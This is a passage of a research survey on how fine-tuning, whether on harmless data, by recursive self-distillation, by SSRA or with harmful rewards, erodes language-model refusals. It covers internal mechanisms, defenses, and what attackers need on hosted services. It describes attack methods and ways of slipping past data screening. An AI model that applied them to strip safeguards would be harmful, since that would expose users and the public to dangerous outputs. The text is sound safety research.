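Three controls help identify the cause. The instruction not to help left compliance about the same or lowered it, so repeated self-distillation doesn't always weaken refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original teacher's 20 safe answers slightly lowered compliance. Praise no longer raised compliance when the teacher kept its original weights, so updating the teacher was essential in this experiment.

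These figures describe the models near their most harmful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the models at different points in training, excluded points where more than 5% of answers were broken, and chose the one with the highest harmful scores on separate validation questions. Longer training eventually made the answers meaningless. A developer who stopped earlier might see much less damage, but couldn't tell from the mathematics scores when to stop.

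The effect grew with model size in the Qwen3 family. The smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) became slightly less compliant, while the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. Added text changes the behavior of larger models more, so self-distillation has a larger change to amplify. Larger models also complied less at the start, so their scores had more room to rise.

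In a more realistic version, another model played a friendly user who gave feedback on Qwen3-14B's answers or stated a preference about how it should explain things. The simulated user was told to accept refusals and never ask for an exception, but compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. When giving feedback, it had to respond positively to everything, so it praised refusals at first and later praised harmful answers instead of discouraging them.

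### Recursive training on harmless requests

The experiments so far used harmful requests. Mixing in harmless ones usually reduced the effect without removing it. When only five of the 20 training requests were harmful and the answers came from the teacher, compliance reached 72% for Qwen3 and 90% for Phi-4. With answers from the student, it was 14% for Qwen3 and 75% for Phi-4. Each mixture had only one training run, so the differences between them may be partly due to chance.

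In early tests, training on only randomly chosen harmless requests didn't raise compliance with harmful ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then used gradients, much as He and colleagues did, to search for harmless requests that would push the model toward harmful answers over safe ones when it trained on them. When the models trained on these requests and the teacher's answers, compliance on SORRY-Bench reached 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4.

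The training data in those runs contained no harmful requests, but the search used both harmful requests and harmful answers from a model the team had already compromised. The result is therefore less alarming as evidence of what happens by accident, but it shows that the harmful requests in the earlier runs weren't essential.

Those percentages also overstate how useful the answers would be to someone seeking to cause harm. The same models scored only 24% and 21% on StrongREJECT, which accounts for how specific and convincing an answer is. Part of the gap may exist because the search used a separate set of SORRY-Bench questions, so the requests it selected could have suited that test better than other tests.

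Choosing the requests with the lowest scores didn't reliably protect the models. Qwen3's compliance fell slightly, but Phi-4's rose from 26% to 55% when it trained on the teacher's answers and to 47% when it trained on its own. This is hard to reconcile with the early finding that random harmless requests did no damage, since the lowest-scoring ones should be even safer. Either the score is a poor guide for Phi-4, or random requests are riskier than they appeared in the early tests.

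### Self-generated data that strengthen refusals

Training on self-generated data can also restore a model's refusals, and two methods do this for reasoning models. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a frozen copy of the model harmful requests with an instruction to refuse. The copy also answers harmless requests as usual. A separate safety classifier discards unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest without seeing the instruction.

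The instruction draws out an ability that the model already has. After this training, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 9.1% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, down from 35.1%. On a set of jailbreaks, the rate fell from 38.4% to 7.4%. The model refused 1.2% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 0.4%, and its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. Results were weaker for some other models. For a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the training roughly halved an overall measure of unsafe answers and needless refusals. Another method, which used a larger model's answers, reduced that measure further but harmed reasoning more.

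Lee and colleagues also explain why a model's own safe answers may disturb its other skills less than someone else's. Let α be the probability that the safety classifier accepts an answer from the original model *p*, and let *p*⁺ be the distribution of its accepted answers. For any other distribution *r* that contains only accepted answers,

$$D(r,p)=-\log\alpha+D(r,p^+)$$

The first term on the right is the unavoidable shift in the model's distribution from removing unsafe answers. If the classifier accepts half of the model's answers, this term is about 0.69. The second term is zero only when the training answers follow the same distribution as the model's own accepted answers. Answers from another model usually increase this term. The instruction to refuse can also increase it, because it changes which safe answers the model gives. Self-generated answers therefore have a theoretical advantage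 only when the instruction changes them less than switching to another model would.

Filtering without the instruction didn't help. On Qwen3-8B, the overall measure of unsafe answers and needless refusals rose from 19.6% to 21.3%, compared with 4.5% for the full method. But the filter was strict. Lee and colleagues kept a request only if all five of the model's answers to it were safe. A request that the model answers safely 95% of the time has about a 77% chance of passing, while one that it answers safely half the time has only about a 3% chance. The filter therefore kept mostly requests that the model already handled well, and a gentler one might have done better.

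*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of loss as recursive self-distillation. The student answers a harmful request, and a frozen teacher instructed to be safe provides the target probabilities at each token. For harmless requests, the teacher's instruction encourages it to help. Because the training uses the student's own answers instead of a fixed collection of safe ones, it can correct mistakes the student currently makes.

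The method works only if the instruction makes the teacher safer. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each changed the original model's answer from unsafe to safe. They then trained three models with three of these instructions, with rates from 9% to 78%. In every model, instructions with higher rates left fewer harmful answers after training. Chance would give that ordering in all three models about once in 216 tries. Across five models, the method gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on fixed self-generated answers, with the largest gains in the smaller models.

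### What separates the harmful methods from the protective ones

Recursive self-distillation and Fu and colleagues' method have nearly the same training objective, yet one can remove refusals and the other strengthens them. They differ in the instructions in the extra text and in whether the teacher changes. The available experiments cover all four combinations, though not on the same models.

| Extra text | Fixed teacher | Teacher changes after each step |
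|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to refuse or be safe | Fewer harmful answers (Lee and colleagues; Fu and colleagues) | Compliance falls or stays about the same (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) |
| Praise | Compliance doesn't rise (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Compliance rises to as much as 97% (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) |

In these tests, either a fixed teacher or an instruction to refuse was enough to prevent the loss of refusals. Serious damage occurred only when both were absent. A fixed teacher limits how far the model can drift, while an instruction to refuse steers each change in a safer direction. However, a fixed teacher with harmless text was tested using only one kind of praise.

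Penalizing movement away from the original model gives little protection when the reward favors harmful answers. The Microsoft attack used such a penalty, and refusals still disappeared. Reinforcement learning does not by itself degrade safety. When Lee and colleagues used GRPO with a reward for safe answers, their overall measure of unsafe answers and needless refusals fell from 48.2% to 37.0% for Qwen3-0.6B. Rewards for solving mathematics or coding problems don't favor harmful answers, but they don't reinforce refusals either.

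## Why do refusals fail when nothing harmful is taught?

Most of the experiments so far measure how often a model refuses, which doesn't reveal what changed inside it. A model that complies with more harmful requests may have stopped distinguishing them from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the loss of refusals, and each is testable.

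| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Forgetting | The model's representations no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones |
| A broken route to refusal | The separation survives, but has less influence on the answer |
| Shallow alignment | Most of the damage lies in an answer's first few tokens, and supplying those tokens brings refusals back |
| Gradient conflict | Harmless examples that don't push the model toward harmful answers leave refusals intact |
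| A curved training path | Refusals weaken even if the first training steps avoid the weights they depend on |

More than one of these can be true, because some describe what breaks and others describe how training breaks it.

### Has the model forgotten what is harmful?

Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on something new. In 2023, Qi and colleagues suggested that this forgetting might explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, but they didn't test the idea. Cao and colleagues tested it on the same 138 fine-tuned models whose compliance they measured.

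They used linear probes, the kind of classifier with which they had separated harmful from harmless requests in the original models. For a representation *h*, a probe computes the score

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

where *w* and *b* come from training the probe on requests that are already labelled harmful or harmless. A high score means that the representation resembles those of harmful requests. The probe only takes a reading and has no effect on the model's answers.

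Cao and colleagues fitted the probes to the original chat models and kept *w* and *b* frozen when testing the fine-tuned versions. A probe refitted to a fine-tuned model could find a new way to separate the requests, which would show only that the information was still somewhere in the model. A frozen probe is a stricter test because it works only if the information keeps its original form.

They took readings at two positions. The first was the last token of the request, by which point the model has processed everything the user wrote. The second was the last of the few fixed tokens that the chat template adds after the request to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. At this position, the model computes the first token of its answer.

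At the end of the request, the frozen probes worked as well on the fine-tuned models as on the originals. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was at least 0.9987 in all 138 models. These included the version of Ministral-8B that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The representations had moved. In models with weakened refusals, they had typically moved by about half the distance between the average harmful and average harmless request. But the movement didn't bring the two groups closer together in the direction that the probe measures.

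This is strong evidence against the simplest version of forgetting, though the evidence is less clear for unfamiliar requests. On requests from collections not used to train the probes, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the original separation, so fine-tuning may blur the distinction a little.

Safety training may also contribute little to a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to three base models that had no safety training. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, almost as well as in the chat models built from them (0.946 to 0.976). A fine-tuned model could therefore keep this ability, which it learned in pretraining, and still lose the tendency to refuse that it learned in safety training.

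General forgetting doesn't fit the evidence well either. Guo and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. Its science accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. The same fine-tuning raised the attack success rate on two versions with extra safety training from zero to 60% and 86%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but refusal clearly degraded more than science accuracy.

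### What changes just before the answer?

At the last token before the answer, fine-tuning did change the probes' readings. Cao and colleagues measured the separation between the two groups as

$$d' = \frac{\text{average harmful score} - \text{average harmless score}}{\text{typical spread within a group}}$$

and divided the result for each fine-tuned model by the result for its original. Models with weakened refusals kept a median of 0.38 of the original separation, while the others kept 0.87. At the end of the request, both groups kept all of it.

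The probes' scores for harmful requests moved toward the harmless side, while their scores for harmless requests stayed where they were. In models with weakened refusals, the gap between the average scores shrank to about 0.53 of its original size, and the spread of the scores grew by a factor of about 1.3. Relative to the spread, the gap therefore fell to about 0.41 of its original size (0.53 / 1.3), close to the measured 0.38. The probes still ranked nearly all harmful requests above harmless ones, but at the original threshold they missed a median of 39% of the harmful ones.

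The fine-tuned models tended to answer the harmful requests that had drifted furthest toward the harmless ones. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request is at 0 and its average harmful request is at 1, the harmful requests they answered had a median position of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those they refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones were still at 0.95. They weren't borderline cases to begin with, because the original model's scores poorly predicted which requests the fine-tuned models would answer.

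Across models, too, the more compliance had risen, the less separation remained, with a rank correlation of −0.87. The probes' readings also changed before most of the behavior did. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, about half the separation was gone after 200 training examples, close to the total lost by the end of training, while compliance had typically risen by less than half of its eventual increase.

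All of this evidence is correlational, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. Some change at this position is unavoidable, because every training answer starts there. To estimate how much, they froze a probe that detects whether a request is longer than usual, which is unrelated to harm. Its separation fell to 0.58 in models with weakened refusals and 0.72 in the others. The harm probe differed much more between the two groups, so a general disturbance can't explain the whole pattern.

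Another reason for caution is that the probe at this position may mostly measure the model's inclination to refuse. In the original models, it flagged between 47% and 83% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, while the probe at the end of the request flagged at most 6%. If the later probe mainly detects an approaching refusal, its readings should fall when refusals do. In that case, the important result is that the harm signal at the earlier position was still strong in models that had largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

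### A broken route from recognition to refusal

Guo and colleagues offer a possible explanation for this contrast. They argue that models learn to represent harmful content during pretraining, and that safety training links those representations to refusals. Harmless fine-tuning disrupts this link, mainly in the last layers, but leaves the representations in place. When they trained a model to refuse with DPO rather than with example answers, fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples still raised its ASR from zero to 67%.

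Part of their evidence concerns Fisher sharpness, which measures how sensitive the model's refusals are to small changes in its weights. Imagine nudging the weights in one part of the model by a tiny fixed amount, in whichever direction disturbs the refusals most. Sharpness describes the size of that disturbance. Its formula is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top} \qquad \text{sharpness} = \max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} v^{\top} F v$$

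where *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is the gradient of the log-probability of refusing the *i*th harmful request, and *v* is a direction in which the weights could move. For a small step of length α in the worst direction, the disturbance is roughly half the sharpness times α².

The team compared a safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. In one weight matrix of the last layer, the sharpness for refusals became 11.2 times as high, so a change to those weights less than a third as large would disturb refusals as much as before. For answers to science questions, sharpness became only 1.2 times as high.

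These figures show where refusals became more sensitive, but not why they failed. Before the damaging training, the aligned model's refusals were about a hundred times less sharp in most layers than those of the model it came from, which would suggest robustness. The rise in the last layer appeared only after that training.

The 11.2 may partly be a by-product of that damage. The gradient for a target token grows as the token becomes less likely. In the simplest case, it is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability, so if the probability of a refusal token falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the squared gradient rises a hundredfold. This can't be the whole explanation, because sharpness in the middle layers fell, but it makes the 11.2 hard to interpret as a cause.

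Guo and colleagues also used the logit lens, which decodes the model's state after each layer as if that layer were the last. After fine-tuning, the signal for words that begin a refusal still grew through the layers, but the signal for words that begin a compliant answer grew earlier and ended up stronger. This evidence is correlational, like the sharpness figures.

### Swapping internal states between models

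Activation patching can provide causal evidence because researchers intervene in the model instead of only observing it. They give two models the same request and copy one layer's activations from the first into the second. If the second model's behavior changes, the copied activations must have caused the change.

Guo and colleagues copied states from the safety-trained model into its fine-tuned version at the position where the answer begins. They measured the refusal margin, the model's preference for starting with a refusal word over a compliant one. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9% of the original margin. Copying in the opposite direction made the safety-trained model prefer a compliant first word.

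This result shows that the damage reaches the last layer, but not that it began there. A model computes its next token almost directly from the last layer's state, so copying that state from a model that refuses will lead to a refusal wherever the damage arose. Copying the state of an earlier layer had a smaller effect, which fits damage that builds up toward the output. However, those patches changed only one position, and later layers also draw on the rest of the request, which could also explain the smaller effect.

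Lee, Lee and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on harmful examples. They copied a layer's state from the original model into the fine-tuned one, at every position and throughout the answer. They treated the effect of patching the last layer as the maximum, and looked for the earliest layer where patching had at least half that effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals returned when they patched a layer about halfway through the model. Fine-tuning had also changed the later layers, but these could still produce refusals when they received undamaged states from earlier layers.

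Cao and colleagues' results for harmless data also suggest that the damage starts before the last layers. The readings for models with weakened and intact refusals began to diverge between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. The evidence therefore supports a broken route better than a break confined to the last layers.

Fine-tuning can break refusals in more than one place, so finding where they can be restored doesn't show where to protect them. When Lee, Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama's 32 layers and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples, the model still stopped refusing. The place where refusals could be restored moved up to layers 27 and 28.

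### How much depends on the first few words?

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that alignment mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that starts as a refusal usually remains one.

Suppose a model starts its answer with a refusal for 98% of harmful requests. It goes on to comply in 1% of those answers, and it keeps complying in 95% of the answers that start compliantly. Overall, it complies with about 3% of harmful requests. If fine-tuning lowers the share of answers that start with a refusal to 50% and changes nothing else, compliance rises to 48%.

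Training on harmless data could plausibly cause such a shift, because the answers almost always start by helping. This would also explain why the position just before the answer changes so much. But answers to mathematics problems start by helping too, and training on them left refusals intact in most of Cao and colleagues' models, so something else must determine which harmless data do damage.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the opening of a response matters by making two fine-tuned models start every answer with an apology, without changing any weights. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with more safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with less. This is causal evidence that the opening matters, although the second model still complied with about a third of harmful requests after apologizing. The test is less informative about whether the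 models still recognized harm, because a model that has just apologized may also refuse a harmless request.

Refusals also returned after very little safety training. Ten safety examples reduced the ASR to zero in Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models' safety-related representations had survived, and ten examples do seem unlikely to teach a model from scratch to recognize many kinds of harm.

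Restoring refusals with extra training is also an intervention, but the result has several possible explanations. The training may have repaired the original refusal mechanism, created a new one, or made the model more inclined to refuse anything. The experiment's ordinary tests were multiple-choice or yes/no questions, which are poor at detecting needless refusals. Recovery isn't always this easy, since brief safety training barely helped one of the self-trained models that Shao and colleagues tested.

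### How can harmless training reach the weights that refusals need?

A broken route and shallow alignment describe what fails, but not why training on harmless data causes the failure. The most direct explanation is gradient conflict, in which some harmless examples push the weights toward harmful answers or away from refusals. But even the lowest-ranked examples did serious damage in Guo and colleagues' comparison, so conflict probably affects how severe the damage is without being necessary for it.

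In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a way for damage to occur without any conflict at the start. They begin with the puzzle of why harmless training weakens refusals. Suppose that refusals depend on only *d* of the *n* independent directions in which the weights can move. On average, a random training step has *d*/*n* of its squared length in those directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in 8 million, so harmless training ought to miss them almost entirely.

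Their answer is that training follows a curved path. The gradient changes as the weights change, so it can turn toward the sensitive directions even if it avoided them at first. A model with two weights shows how. Let *x* affect the new task and *y* affect refusals, with both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be −*x* − *cxy*, where *c* is a positive number. At the start, changing *y* makes no difference to the loss, so the first step changes only *x*. Once *x* is above zero, raising *y* lowers the loss as well, and training begins to move it. After a short training time *t*,

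$$x \approx t \qquad y \approx \frac{c\,t^2}{2} \qquad \text{damage} \approx \frac{\lambda y^2}{2} \approx \frac{\lambda c^2 t^4}{8}$$

where λ is the sharpness of the refusals in the *y* direction. The damage is tiny at first, but doubling the training time makes it 16 times as large. If the first step had already pointed in the sensitive direction, damage would start sooner and grow with the square of the time, so doubling the time would make it only four times as large.

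Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law for early training. Their result requires that refusals depend on a small number of sensitive directions, that the first training step nearly avoids those directions, and that the curvature of the new task's loss then bends the training path toward them. They call this combination the Alignment Instability Condition.

Springer and colleagues' measurements support the requirement of a few sensitive directions. Guo and colleagues also found that sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals than for science answers. But Springer and colleagues didn't measure whether curvature bends the path toward these directions, because that would take too much computation. The loss of safety is inevitable only where all the requirements hold, although they describe it as inevitable. In their experiments, training Llama-3.2-3B with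 LoRA on 100 mathematics problems barely changed its average harm score, which went from 1.11 to 1.10.

They also tested whether the final change in a model's weights overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights of two small models, more damaging datasets generally produced more overlap. The exception was a set of Alpaca examples selected for their resemblance to harmful ones, which did a lot of damage without unusually high overlap. Under LoRA, overlap and harm had no clear relationship. This is correlational evidence that the sensitive directions matter, but it doesn't show that the path curved, because the measure compares only the start and end of training.

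The available timing data don't show the slow start that the theory predicts. In Cao and colleagues' runs with weakened refusals, compliance rose early and then began to level off. This doesn't refute the theory, because it covers only the very beginning of training and describes damage in terms of changes in probabilities, not the share of requests answered. A proper test would need measurements after the first few steps.

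### Does SSRA work the same way?

SSRA trains the model to represent harmful requests like harmless ones. Benign fine-tuning may have a similar effect, even though its loss contains nothing about harmful requests. Cao and colleagues found that it moves the model's representations of harmful requests, just before the answer, toward the harmless side and leaves those of harmless requests in place. The two terms of SSRA's loss reward both of these outcomes.

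How closely SSRA resembles benign fine-tuning depends on which token it acts on. Gong and colleagues describe it as the last token, which could mean the last token of the request or of the template. If it is the end of the template, SSRA is designed to cause what benign fine-tuning causes as a side effect. If it is the end of the request, SSRA acts on the distinction that survived in all 138 of Cao and colleagues' models, and may do a different kind of damage.

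Earlier work on other attacks suggests that two models can stop refusing for different reasons. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) found that fine-tuning on openly harmful examples disrupted the signal in the higher layers that helps a model recognize harmful instructions.

The vectors that SSRA changes may also matter when fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, at least in some models. Training on mathematics data slightly increased Llama's ASR. Gong and colleagues' defense, which moves the vectors for harmful requests back to their original positions, removed most or all of that increase, but it had mixed results on Mistral.

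This comparison is an inference, because no study appears to have tested SSRA the way Cao and colleagues tested benign fine-tuning. Researchers could do so by fitting probes to the original model, freezing them, and applying them at both positions after an SSRA attack. The result would matter for monitoring, because a probe at the end of the request can still detect harmful requests after benign fine-tuning, but SSRA might disable it along with the refusals.

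## What must the attacker have, and what does dropping harmful answers change?

SSRA acts on vectors inside the model, so an attacker must be able to read those vectors and train on them. An attacker who weakens refusals with ordinary harmless data may only need to upload a file. These requirements determine who can carry out an attack and against which models, so a weak attack may matter more than a strong one if far more people can use it.

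### Four positions

Someone who holds a model's weights can use every method covered so far. Gong and colleagues point out that a developer can't intervene once the weights are public, so any protection must already be in the model. The main limit is hardware. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. But Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion parameters. According to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026), running the full version takes at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory, which 16 Nvidia H200 chips can provide, and a compressed version takes 600 gigabytes. Training needs more memory than running, even with LoRA, so most people who download such a model would have to rent machines to retrain it.

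Many customers of hosted fine-tuning can only upload data, and the provider decides how to train on it. An attacker in this position may not want the harmful answers themselves. Huang and colleagues describe a customer who makes a model unsafe to frame the provider, which can't easily deny responsibility for harmful answers that come from its own servers. If the training data were harmless, the provider would also have no harmful file to point to as evidence against the customer.

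Some services let customers write their own training objective or define a reward, but keep the weights on the provider's machines during training. Customers can then carry out attacks that they couldn't by only uploading a file, though they still have less access than someone who holds the weights.

In the fourth position, a customer damages the model's safety by accident, like the company that trains a tutor for high school students. This customer needs no skill in attacking models and may never learn of the damage.

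The table shows what each method requires. The ratings for computing and skill are rough judgments relative to the other methods.

| Method | Access | Harmful requests | Judge model | Computing | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | File upload or weights | Yes, with harmful answers | No | Low | Low |
| SSRA | Weights and internal vectors | A few dozen | No | Low | Moderate |
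| Ordinary harmless data | File upload or weights | No | No | Low | Low |
| Examples of an obedient identity | File upload or weights | No | No | Low | Low |
| Harmless examples selected by gradient | Weights of a model for scoring, then file upload or weights | Usually, with answers, for the scoring | No | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reward for harmful answers | Control of the reward and the training | One or more | Yes | High | High |
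| Recursive self-distillation | Control of the training process | Yes, for training or for the search | Only to choose when to stop | Moderate | High |
| Self-training on mathematics or code | Control of the training process | No | No, but something must check the solutions | High | High |

Most of the deliberate methods don't need harmful answers, but they require the attacker to have something else, such as the model's weights, a judge or control of the training. The two methods that need only a harmless file are among the least predictable.

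### What hosted services offer in late 2026

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service on which Qi and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and in July it shut out organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on January 14. OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notice.

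Customers' posts on OpenAI's forum show some of its checks. *Fine-tuning blocked* quotes a message rejecting a training file because it contained too many examples that violated OpenAI's policies. The customer insisted the data were clean, so the screening may also block harmless files. Another post, *`refusals_v3` moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, includes a log of a safety test that OpenAI runs on the model after training.

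Microsoft also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 it extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers, according to *Fine-tune gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini only on Microsoft Foundry* (davevoutila, 2026). Its May 2026 documentation lists training on example answers, preferences and rewards. Microsoft charges from $1.70 per million tokens, so one pass through 1,000 examples of 250 tokens each could cost as little as 43 cents. Customers can adjust some training settings, though fewer than if they ran the training themselves. These settings matter because the learning rate and batch size affect how much harmless data damages safety.

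Microsoft advises customers to start with 50 to 100 examples and to use at least 500 for a finished product. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, a few hundred harmless examples caused most of the loss in safety, so a customer who follows this advice could have enough data to weaken refusals. However, those experiments used open-weight models, and the results may not apply to Microsoft's hosted models.

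A 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks. The first stops the job if it finds too much harmful content in the training data. The second simulates conversations with the finished model and blocks deployment if too many of its answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds. If the dataset is harmless, the first check has nothing to find, so only the second can block the model. When a model fails the second check, the customer receives a message suggesting that they review their training data, which is little help if the data contain nothing harmful.

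Training on rewards gives Microsoft's customers more influence over what the model learns, because they design the grader that scores its answers. In April 2026, Microsoft let customers use three versions of GPT-4.1 as graders when training the reasoning model o4-mini (Microsoft, 2026). The attack by Russinovich and colleagues also depends on a reward the attacker chooses, but they ran it on open-weight models, where no provider could inspect the requests or test the result.

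Microsoft's service also hosts open-weight models, including Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.3 70B, which Microsoft added in December 2025. An attacker can download these models and avoid the provider's checks, so for open models the checks mainly protect customers who damage a model by accident.

### How far custom objectives go

Thinking Machines' training service, Tinker, lets customers write their own loss functions without direct access to the model's internal vectors. The company's *Custom Loss Functions* explains how this works. The server runs the model on the customer's data and returns the log-probability of each target token. The customer's computer uses these to calculate the loss and its rate of change with respect to each log-probability. It sends those rates back, and the server uses them to update the weights.

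Write *a*<sub>*t*</sub> for the log-probability of target token *t*, and *L* for the customer's loss. The chain rule from calculus gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_t}\,\nabla_\theta a_t$$

The customer's computer calculates the first factor in each term, and the server calculates the second. The result is the exact gradient of any smooth loss that depends only on the log-probabilities, including preference-training losses such as DPO.

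Some newer training services, such as Fireworks AI's, let customers define custom losses using log-probabilities. This isn't enough for SSRA, whose loss depends on the distance between internal vectors. Two requests can have quite different vectors and still give the same target token the same probability, so log-probabilities don't contain the information SSRA needs. Gong and colleagues ruled out SSRA against closed models in 2025, and these services don't seem to change that. Training with rewards fits these services much better because it works through token probabilities.

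Both companies run the loss function on the customer's computer. The provider receives the data and the gradients, but not the loss function's code. To find out what a customer is trying to achieve, the provider has to look at the data or test the trained model. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use*, revised in January 2026, allow the company to monitor customers but don't require it to. They also allow customers to download the weights of certain open models, including versions the customers have modified.

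Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places hosted fine-tuning between ordinary access to a model and full release. Hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than ordinary access, but the provider can still watch how customers use the model and cut them off, unless they have downloaded the modified weights.

### Why the change could be large

Harmful fine-tuning requires someone to write, generate or obtain text that is sometimes dangerous or illegal to publish. A provider can search for this text, and it remains as evidence afterward. A harmless dataset contains no such text to find. SSRA falls in between, because its list of harmful requests would still look suspicious. Neither SSRA nor an attack using a harmless dataset requires the attacker to produce or check harmful answers.

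Harmless data also make intent harder to prove. An attacker would struggle to explain training a model on a hundred detailed answers about committing fraud, but could easily give an innocent reason for training it on part of Alpaca, since most people who do so have one. An investigator would then need other evidence, such as how the person chose the examples or what they asked the model afterward.

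The largest change may be that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety without anyone intending harm. Suppose 10,000 companies fine-tune a model, and one in a thousand is malicious. If every malicious company succeeds, there are ten deliberately damaged models. If harmless training weakens refusals for just 5% of the other companies, there are about 500 more. These numbers are invented, but they show why accidents could outnumber attacks even if each harmless training run carries a small risk. The accidental damage would usually be less severe, and it would matter only if someone asked the model for something harmful. But a company's model may serve thousands of people, and the company would have no reason to suspect the damage.

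### Why the change could be small

An attacker who wants harmful training data can already find it. Gong and colleagues used two public collections, each with a hundred harmful requests and answers. The answers in one came from text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model, and those in the other came from a version of Llama trained on Alpaca. If models that old could write the answers, an attack that works without harmful answers saves the attacker little work.

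An attacker also doesn't need to have any of the dangerous information they want, because training on harmful answers about one subject can remove the model's refusals on others. When Gong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on ten harmful examples that all concerned illegal activity, its ASR on other subjects rose by 61 percentage points.

Harmful examples also tend to degrade safety more than SSRA does, and usually much more than harmless data, some of which has almost no effect. Huang and colleagues report that training Llama-2-7B on a standard movie-review sentiment dataset hardly affected its harmfulness, while training on harmful data raised it substantially.

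People can also remove refusals from open-weight models by editing the weights directly, without any training.

Dropping harmful answers changes little for an attacker who holds the weights. No provider screens the data, so the attacker has little reason to prefer a weaker or more complicated method. SSRA matters more as evidence about refusals than as a new danger.

Dropping harmful answers matters more for closed models on hosted services, where a filter for harmful text is one of the main barriers. But SSRA can't run there, so the concern is mainly fine-tuning on harmless data, which has been tested mostly on open models. When Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on harmless data through OpenAI's service, it became safer on average. We can reasonably conclude that screening the data isn't enough, but not that a harmless file will reliably break a current hosted model.

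For accidental damage, the absence of harmful answers makes a substantial difference in either setting, because advice to keep harmful examples out of the training data doesn't help a company that never had any.

### The stakes depend on what the model knows

Training a model to comply can expose what it already knows. If the training data contain nothing dangerous, they can't add dangerous knowledge. A rough way to see why this matters is to write *c* for the probability that a model complies with a harmful request, and *k* for the probability that a compliant answer gives the user serious help that they couldn't easily find elsewhere. Then

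$$\text{probability of serious help} = c \times k$$

Suppose an attack raises *c* from 2% to 80%. For a weak model with *k* = 1%, the probability of serious help rises from 0.02% to 0.8%. For a much more capable model with *k* = 50%, it rises from 1% to 40%. The ASR is the same in both cases, but the second attack is far more dangerous.

This is why we can't infer much from results on Llama-2 about how much harm the same attack could do today. Thinking Machines gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and written working attacks without human guidance. If open-weight models reach that level, losing their refusals will be much more serious than it was in 2023.

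Capability can rise more in some subjects than in others. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out by reasoning. A model that never saw those documents would have less to reveal, even if it never refused. But Thinking Machines treats this as an open question, because a model that reasons well enough might work out some of the missing findings.

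Reinforcement learning can do more than draw out what a model already knows or can do. Rewarding a model for completing a task can make it better at that task even if nobody supplies a correct answer, and a model that can search the web can find information it never learned in training. Such methods could make a model both more willing and more able to cause harm.

### Worst-case tests by developers

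Developers of open-weight models now sometimes attack their own models before releasing them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, a model family it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. Besides removing refusals, they tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises that required breaking into practice systems.

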